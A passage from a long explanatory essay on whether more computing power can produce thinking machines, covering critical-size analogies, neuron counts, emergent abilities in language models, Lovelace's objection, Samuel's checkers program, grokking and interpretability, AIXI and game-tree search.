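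*From Idea to Reality* also describes Nils Aall Barricelli's early simulations, which show that copying with mutation is not enough for this. He filled a row of squares with whole numbers. A number n copied itself n squares to the right, or to the left if it was negative. When two numbers were due to be copied into the same square, a different number went there instead, as a mutation. The numbers reproduced and mutated but never became anything more than numbers. Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. This change led to cooperating groups, which repaired damage, picked up parasites and got better at surviving in computer runs at Princeton in the 1950s.

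Computing has a comparable threshold, universality, and it is surprisingly low. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with only four states and six symbols. So ordinary computers passed this threshold long ago, and making them larger does not take them across another of the same kind.

### Turing's atomic pile

Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. In a small pile, an incoming neutron sets off a reaction that soon dies out because too many of the neutrons it releases escape, but in a large enough pile the reaction keeps growing. He thought that most human minds were "subcritical", so that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a few people a single idea can set off a whole theory. He considered animal minds very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made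 supercritical but did not answer. He called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it was a convincing argument.

In this analogy, if each idea leads to r new ideas on average, then one idea leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … ideas, including itself. When r is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − r), so an r of 0.5 gives 2 ideas, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. At r = 1 the sum grows without limit. A gradual change in r can therefore have an abrupt effect near this critical point.

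But the critical point is a value of r, which depends on more than size. A block of pure natural uranium never becomes critical, however large it is. The builders of the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had to space lumps of uranium through very pure graphite, which slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms. Similarly, when Turing applied the analogy to people, he did not suggest that the few with supercritical minds have larger brains.

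### Machines that wake up

Science fiction mostly left out the condition about arrangement. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities on the Moon keep adding hardware to their main computer until it has one and a half times as many components as a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", published a couple of years earlier, the world's telephone network wakes up after satellites link its exchanges. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge turned the idea into a forecast. His 1993 essay on the "technological singularity" listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise, including large computer networks waking up together with their users.

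Heinlein put the brain at ten billion neurons. The modern count is 86 billion, so his computer would have had far fewer parts than a brain. A single Nvidia B200 processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, but nobody expects it to think. The comparison is unfair because a transistor does much less than a neuron. Still, it shows why von Neumann was right to worry about the definition of a part, since we learn little from counting components until we know what each one does and how they are connected.

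### Elephants, whales and crows

Neurons are at least roughly similar from one animal to another, so animals are a better test. Researchers can count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons, and counting those in a small sample. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method on four men's brains in 2009, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used it on an African elephant's in 2014, and Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues used it on birds' in 2016. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues instead counted cells in thin slices of pilot whale neocortex and scaled up.

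| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or in the corresponding part of a bird's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | not counted | 37 billion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, so the total number of neurons does not predict human-level thinking. About 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The critical size might instead apply to the cortex, where people have almost three times as many neurons as elephants. But the pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as we do. Researchers who count neurons by dissolving brain tissue have doubted whale figures this high, so I would not rest the whole case against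 a critical size on this one.

Ravens are a problem for the idea of a critical size because they have small brains but do well on some tests of planning. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but the part comparable to a mammal's cortex has about as many neurons as the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is nearly four times as heavy. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would put aside a tool they could use only later, and did about as well as apes in similar tests, though apes have several times as many cortical neurons.

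The number of neurons probably still matters, since no animal with a few million neurons plans ahead as a raven does. Comparisons between species are hard to interpret. Whales may be cleverer than we can tell, because they have no hands, live in the sea and cannot take our tests. People also have language, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned. Humans 50,000 years ago had brains as large as ours but could not read or do long division. The difference is what people have learned since, which in a computer would be part of the program.

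Among living people, brain size has a modest relation to intelligence test scores. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24, which means that about 6 per cent of the variation in scores goes with variation in brain size. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.19 in more than 13,000 British adults. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain reportedly weighed about 2,000 grams, and that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, about half as much. If there is a critical size for human thought, healthy adults across the ordinary range of brain sizes are above it.

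### Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Animals differ in too many ways besides brain size to provide a clean test of whether there is a critical size. Language models allow a better test, because their developers can build the same design in many sizes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as the model, its data and its training compute grow. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to this trend. Scores on particular tasks do not always improve as smoothly.

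*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. On a typical graph, the score stays near chance while training compute grows by several factors of ten, and then rises well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of short sums and multiplications until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

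The survey's best evidence for raw scale comes from a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the cause was the network's structure or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had suggested, with about eight times as much training compute.

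However, these results do not point to one critical size. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, whereas models needed 2.5 × 10^24 for Word in Context, nearly 30,000 times as much. The figure also varies between models for the same ability. The short sums took about five times as much compute in Google's LaMDA models as in GPT-3. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data might lower it.

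### When the score creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right (p^10) |
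|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases success on the whole task by less than 3 percentage points, while the smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it by 49 points. A short test makes the contrast look sharper, because a model with p = 0.5 has about a 91 per cent chance of getting none of 100 questions right. It then seems to lack the ability completely, even though it gets half the steps right.

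Multiple-choice marking can have a similar effect. A model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while the most probable wrong option stays at 0.28, the mark goes from zero to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved steadily with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. In simple image networks, they created an "emergent ability" by choosing a suitably harsh score.

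A sudden jump in a model's score can still matter in practice, since an accountant has little use for a total with nine correct digits out of ten. But it is not by itself evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model, and where it occurs depends on the task. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right completes 60 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 0.6 per cent of hundred-step tasks. To complete 90 per cent of the hundred-step tasks, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right.

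The calculation also assumes that nothing corrects errors. Von Neumann did a similar calculation for the brain in 1949. He took 10^10 neurons, each active ten times a second for 60 years, which makes about 2 × 10^20 activations. If any single failure were fatal, a neuron could fail only about once in that many activations, and he doubted that neurons are anywhere near that reliable. He concluded that organisms must detect errors and work around them. A machine that checks its work can likewise succeed far more often than p^10 implies, so better organisation can move the apparent threshold even if each step is no more reliable.

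### Thresholds in the training loss

Harsh marking does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models twelve tests. On eight, scores improved steadily from the beginning of training. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and improved after that. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11 per cent.

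For the exam questions, the researchers also replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model gave to the correct option. This score can rise gradually, but it too started to improve only around the same loss.

Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights all followed the same curve, so the threshold depended on how well a model had learned to predict its training text, not directly on its size. A smaller model can predict text as well as a larger one if it trains on enough data. Du and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights and used less training compute than GPT-3, which has 175 billion, but did better on MMLU. LLaMA-13B was trained on more text, and its developers had filtered that text better.

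*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small artificial task, where models had to recall a sequence they had seen earlier and continue it. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but all sizes learned it at about the same loss, except the smallest model on one measure. The number 2.2 has no general meaning, since a different body of text or a different way of dividing it into tokens would give a different number. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that the relation between loss and ability can disappear when a test differs too much from the training data.

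### The same model, trained twice

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a model's training starts. Because training is expensive, most studies of scale train only one model at each size, so their results don't show whether a jump in performance came from size or from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly failed and a group that did well. Performance jumped from one size to the next with some seeds and improved steadily with others. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size.

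The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on the model's error on its worst digit, so the split was not caused by the scoring method. Each model tended either to have the skill or to lack it, but the probability of acquiring it changed smoothly over most of the range.

The experiment also showed a real minimum number of layers. Models with a single layer never learned to handle the longer sums, however wide that layer was. Successful models appeared abruptly once there were three layers, well before most seeds succeeded. Each layer uses the results of the layer below it, so extra layers allow more steps in sequence, which extra width does not. Wei and colleagues had suggested such a threshold in 2022, because a problem that takes a certain number of successive steps may need at least about that many layers.

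Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and randomised their last layers. They retrained each from 80 different random starts on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller model's results fell into two groups. Some versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or better. The larger model consistently scored around that level or above, and so did the smaller one when questions made up more than 20 per cent of the mixture. Adding relevant data therefore had the same effect as tripling the number of weights, although the skill the models learned was largely how to format an answer.

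In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They used copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The skill appeared suddenly, at a different point in training for each seed, and on average earlier in larger models.

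The sudden change occurred in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses at each point. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into a copy of the model saved just before it, which produced most of the improvement in performance. In a separate artificial task, they steered the network's attention towards the correct pattern from the start, and it learned the task almost immediately.

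These small models needed a particular internal arrangement, which training found by a partly random search. It emerged sooner and more often in larger models, perhaps because they have more heads that might happen to form it. Moravec compared researchers' contributions to lottery tickets, and extra heads may work similarly. Small models can also change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden shifts on several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words the models produce.

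### Which threshold survives

A jump on a graph is weak evidence of a threshold until someone has ruled out other explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump still appears with a different score, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately. It also recommends checking whether a mechanism inside the model explains the jump. Berti and colleagues give most weight to the mechanism, and they note that most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested by that standard. The work on attention heads comes close to meeting it, but only for a few very simple skills.

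The best-supported threshold is a minimum size for one skill, given a particular design, training method and set of data. A system smaller than this can't learn the skill, however lucky its training. Extra capacity beyond the minimum makes success more likely, and better data or a better design can also help. The evidence from animals and language models does not point to a single size at which thinking in general begins.

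This is consistent with the weaker threshold that the bottleneck claim requires, but it does not support the claim that computing power is sufficient by itself. Human-level thinking covers a huge range of tasks, so a system approaching it would cross many separate minimums, some early and some very late. A single figure for training compute, such as those in some laws, can therefore only be a rough guide to what a model can do.

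It also means that failure in small models is poor evidence about large ones. Early models' scores on Word in Context gave no sign that PaLM would succeed. Flat scores don't show whether the next model will cross the minimum or whether no model of that design ever will.

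## Does a computer do only what is programmed into it?

Training produced the attention heads that Baherwani and colleagues found in their small models. Nobody designed them, and the researchers had to examine the models' internals to learn what the heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, often made to people who expect computers to think, that a computer does only what people program it to do. If that claim is right in the sense people usually intend, a more powerful computer can carry out human ideas faster but will never have an ability that people did not know how to give it.

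### What Lovelace wrote

The classic statement of the view that a computer does only what is programmed into it comes from *Notes by the Translator* (1843), by the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. The notes accompany her translation of an article on Babbage's Analytical Engine, and the last one opens with a warning against exaggerating what the engine could do. Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths, and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

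Later writers have taken at least three different claims from this passage:

- A computer follows its instructions.
- The people who write the instructions can foresee what the computer will do.
- A computer cannot do anything better than the people who made it.

A computer follows its instructions unless the hardware develops a fault. But neither of the other claims follows from this, and Lovelace's own notes count against both. She stressed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, so long as people knew the series of operations. She also expected it to remove the errors that human calculators made. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients for the irregularities in the Moon's motion, of which only 101 agreed completely between calculations and 14 differed in sign. She suggested giving the engine arbitrary rules to see what numbers came out, though she considered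 this little more than a philosophical amusement.

So she required people to know the method, but not to know the answer or be able to calculate it as reliably as the engine. With a machine that learns, people may not know the method.

### Why programs surprise their authors

In 1950, Turing discussed the objection that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He thought a better objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, but he answered that machines surprised him very often, mainly because he worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly.

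Even a careful programmer can be surprised by a program. Turing pointed out that it is a mistake to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Deep Blue's programmers knew every rule it followed, but they could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov without doing the same enormous calculation, and they could not have beaten him themselves. There is no general shortcut for predicting what a program will do, since no method can determine for every program even whether it will eventually stop.

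Deep Blue still satisfies Lovelace's condition, because its programmers knew how it chose its moves.

### A machine that learns like a child

Turing calculated that sixty people would need fifty years to write a program for his imitation game by hand, and remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program.

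Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it.

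The simplest way to teach such a machine is by reward and punishment. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward makes it more likely to. Turing taught one machine a few things this way, but he did not consider the experiment really successful. He also thought the method was limited because each reward or punishment carries very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The teacher therefore needs another way to communicate, such as a language for giving orders.

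Turing argued that a machine can change some of its own rules as it learns. This may seem paradoxical, since the rules are supposed to describe everything the machine does, but he answered that the rules of learning stay fixed and only less fundamental rules change. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States. He also expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which made Lovelace's objection seem strange to him.

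### Samuel's checkers player

In 1959 an IBM engineer, Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that he had taught to play the game, also called draughts, in his spare time. Exhaustive search was out of the question, since he estimated that following every possible line of play would take about 10^21 centuries on a machine far faster than his. Instead, the program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score,

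score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces. Each f measures some feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a weight. The program assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score, and worked backwards from there to find its own best move.

Samuel supplied a list of 38 features but did not specify their weights, or even whether each was good or bad. The program chose 16 of them and set the weights as it played against a copy of itself. After each move, it compared its earlier score for the position with a new score based on looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. It moved features that did not seem to matter to the back of a reserve list and replaced them with others.

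Samuel deliberately gave his checkers program no standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play well. In the first seven games of one series, it played extremely badly. By the third group of seven, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". Samuel concluded that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. That is a modest standard for a checkers player, but meeting it disproves the claim that a machine can't do better than its maker.

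Samuel himself had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had specified the opposite, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose all your pieces. The program was also limited by the features it used to judge positions. Samuel could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features.

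Samuel mentioned a more general approach, in which reward and punishment would train a randomly connected network with no particular task built in. But the networks people could build or simulate in 1959 were tiny compared with those of animals, so he thought practical results were a long way off. His machine could run a better-organised program that could learn only certain things. Computing power therefore affected how much of the program he had to write himself.

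### The exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used checkers programs like this one to attack the idea that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this idea made people complacent because they inferred that a machine must always remain under its makers' control. In his view, machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them both effective and dangerous.

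Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour. But he worried that if a machine works much faster than its operators can follow, they may not know to turn it off until it is too late. For example, someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also compared such machines to the genies and talismans of folk tales, which grant exactly what people ask for.

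Samuel answered in the same journal in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his answer, in which he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by following rules the programmer specified.

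Samuel and Wiener were mostly arguing about different things. Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from, while Wiener was asking whether people will understand what a machine is doing in time to correct it. Samuel's account is true of the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do, but the owner still goes bankrupt. If Samuel had got one sign wrong in his own program, it would have followed its instructions just as exactly and played give-away checkers.

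Twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears were largely unjustified, and noted that Wiener had once been much calmer. In 1952 Wiener had expected computers always to be far less complex than the human brain. Samuel pointed out that Wiener could not have foreseen chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. Wiener's earlier confidence had therefore depended partly on a hardware limit that did not last.

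### How training produces a program

Modern neural networks are closer to the general approach that Samuel put aside than to his checkers player. People usually train them by gradient descent, which works like this:

1. People choose the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations, and the computer fills in the weights with small random numbers.
2. The computer runs some examples through the network and calculates the loss, its average error on them.
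3. For every weight, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.
4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
5. It repeats this with new examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

In symbols, each step replaces a weight w with w − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

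Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. In its one training example, x is 2 and y is 10. If w starts at 3, the model predicts 6, and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2x(wx − y), which is −16, so w should increase. With a learning rate η of 0.05, w becomes 3.8, the prediction rises to 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 4.28, and after ten steps it is about 4.99. Nobody typed in the correct value, 5. A person could have worked it out from this example, but could not work out billions of weights from trillions of words of text.

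A method called backpropagation calculates all the gradients together by working backwards from the loss, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Backpropagation largely avoids Turing's problem with rewards and punishments. A child punished with a blow learns only that something was wrong, whereas a gradient gives the direction in which each weight should change.

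People write little of a trained neural network themselves. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program from 2023, has about 300 lines of code for the network and 300 for the training, plus the standard software libraries it uses. With suitable text, this code can train a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 124 million weights. A smaller network trained with the same code on the works of Shakespeare produces imitation Shakespeare.

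The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits. Turing's sixty programmers would need almost 300,000 years to write that many, even if they knew what to write.

### The network that used trigonometry

A network with many learned weights might only have memorised its examples, rather than found a method its makers did not give it. Neel Nanda and colleagues settled this question for one small network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

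The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the answers to these but got most of the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it quickly improved on the pairs it had never seen, until it got almost all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the weights were computing. The network had learned to place each number at a point on a circle, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. For a whole number k, let ω = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), represents b in the same way, and combines them according to the identities

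cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).

This adds the two angles. Going all the way round the circle returns to the starting point, so the remainder takes care of itself. The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc),

which has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer.

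With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the circle with k = 14 gives the correct answer, 37, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 45 a score of 0.998. But if all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4, because the circles with k = 35 and k = 52 give 45 negative scores.

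The researchers checked this explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Removing any of the five made its answers worse, while removing all the others made them slightly better. They also found that the trigonometric method developed gradually during the long period when the network still failed on new pairs. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers, so a test score alone would have given the wrong idea of when the network learned to add.

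People had written a general network, a loss and a training procedure, and had supplied correct answers, but nobody had written any trigonometry into the program. Networks that started from different random weights learned to use different frequencies. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that fairly small changes to the design can lead a network to learn a different method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The people who wrote the training code could not have predicted which method a network would learn.

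### What researchers find inside large models

Modular addition has a neat solution, so it might be a special case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights, trained on general text. The models represented whole numbers along a helix, a line that winds around several circles as it advances. The researchers found evidence that the models add by rotating positions on this helix, much as Nanda's network does, but they could not trace every step of the calculation.

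Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model used two sets of components in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the usual school explanation about carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people, but had separately learned a method of adding that no one had explained to it.

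The same study found that the model often prepares a rhyme before it writes the line. Before it began the second line of a couplet, components for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were already active, and they affected how the line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in a different word. Nobody had programmed it to plan ahead, and it was trained to predict one token at a time.

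These explanations cover only a small part of what such models do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much. The model had been on sale for months by then. This matches Wiener's expectation fairly well, because people can find out how the machine works, but often only after it is in use.

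### Is training just indirect programming?

Someone who sides with Lovelace can answer that people still programmed all of this, but less directly. They chose the data, the objective and the architecture, and if they also fix the random numbers and the order of the examples, the weights follow by arithmetic. In Nanda's experiments, for example, the network needed weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the researchers had added, to move from memorising to the trigonometric method. Samuel could fairly have called what the network learned "subsidiary". A recent defence of Lovelace in The American Scholar holds that a computer cannot think, and that its value lies in preserving our thoughts in a form that a machine can execute.

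This description fits a payroll program. It fits the modular addition network much less well, because nobody put the trigonometric method into it. Nanda and colleagues had to discover the method afterwards by studying the network. "Indirect programming" is a reasonable name for training as long as it does not suggest that the programmer knows the method. A dog breeder does not know how to build a dog's nose, but could be said to have made the breed by choosing which dogs mate.

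Using "programmed" this broadly also weakens the argument that computers can't think. *Can Computers Think?* (Creative Computing, 1977) quotes a well-known AI researcher who called it "indubitably true" that computers do only what they are programmed to do, but thought that none of the usual conclusions follow. He argued that people also think and learn because of a program, which their biology gives them and their experience changes. If a training procedure and its data count as programming, then so do genes and schooling, and it is no longer clear why being programmed should prevent anything from thinking.

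Another version of the objection is that a model trained on human work can only be as good as the people who produced it. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model only on games between players rated no higher than 1000, a weak amateur level. When the model almost always played the move it gave the highest probability, it performed at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. The advantage disappeared when the training games came from players rated up to 1500, whose mistakes were probably more alike. Copying people can therefore take a model past their level, but only to a limited extent. A system that learns from the results of its own play, as AlphaGo Zero did, does not depend on human examples.

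Human choices still limit what a trained system can do. The architecture rules out some computations, the data may leave out what the system needs, and training improves only what the objective measures. People must be able to set up a successful search for a program and recognise a good result, but they don't need to be able to write the program themselves. McCarthy's view that a computer's abilities match the mechanisms its designers understand is therefore wrong for systems that learn, although somebody still has to understand how to make a system learn.

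A machine can gain a skill without engineers building it into the circuits, though some people object that human-level thinking would have to be built in this way. General-purpose chips contain no particular skill. The processor that runs a language model can also simulate the weather or draw the scenery in a video game. Before training, a language model's weights are random and it produces gibberish. After training, it may write a working program or a passable sonnet, though it runs the same code on the same chips and performs the same number of operations for each token. Only the values of the weights have changed. An engineer could etch those values permanently into a chip to make the model run faster, but they would still have come from training.

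## How far can more power make up for a poor program?

Training is one way to turn computing power into a program. In principle, one could also try every possible program and keep the ones that work, which is much cruder and needs hardly any ideas.

### Unlimited power and a short program

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent, AIXI, that works like this. It keeps a record of everything it has done, what it observed after each action and what rewards it received. To choose its next action, it does the following:

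1. It finds every program that would have produced exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Each such program is a possible explanation of the world.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in binary digits, so simpler explanations count for more.
3. It runs the programs forward to see what each one predicts for every possible course of action.
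4. It starts on the course of action with the highest weighted average reward.

Suppose AIXI has received the digits 0101010101. One program that would explain them prints 01 forever. Another prints 01 five times and then switches to ones, which requires extra instructions. If those instructions are 20 binary digits long, AIXI gives the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first.

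Hutter's definition of AIXI fits on one line and contains nothing about chess, language or vision, which makes it the best case for the view that power can replace ideas. But no computer can run AIXI at any speed, because it would first have to know which programs will ever produce an output, and no method can determine that for every program. Hutter also defined a limited version that considers only programs of up to l binary digits and runs each for at most t steps, so a single decision takes roughly t × 2^l steps. A thousand binary digits can store 125 characters, about one longish sentence. There are about 10^301 programs of that length, and the agent has to go through them all every time it acts.

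Even with unlimited power, people must still choose a programming language, and that choice affects how long each program is. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice can ruin AIXI. They constructed a language in which the simplest explanation of the world is that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine gives reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never finds out that the explanation is false.

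Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that runs on an ordinary computer, and published it in 2011. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man from experience alone. To make this possible, the researchers used human ideas about where to look. They replaced every program with one family of statistical predictors, and every course of action with a sample.

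### Trying every move

Exhaustive search runs into the same problem in a single board game. If each position has b legal moves, a program that looks d moves ahead has to examine b^d final positions. In chess, b is about 35. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions per second. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would need to examine all b^d positions.

| Moves ahead, counting both players' | Final positions | Time for all of them | Time with the best possible pruning |
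|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds | under a thousandth of a second |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 160 days | half a second |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 535 years | 18 seconds |

There are about 10^123 possible chess games in which each side makes 40 moves. The million-fold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted in 1976 would let a program that examines every continuation look ahead just under two more moves for each player.

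The last column comes from a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves the game level. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop B without examining the other 34 replies, since B is already worse than A. If the program always happens to look at the best moves first, the number of final positions it examines falls from b^d to about 2b^(d/2), and it still chooses a move of the same value. For a search 12 moves deep, pruning would then speed up the program as much as running it on a machine nearly a billion times faster.

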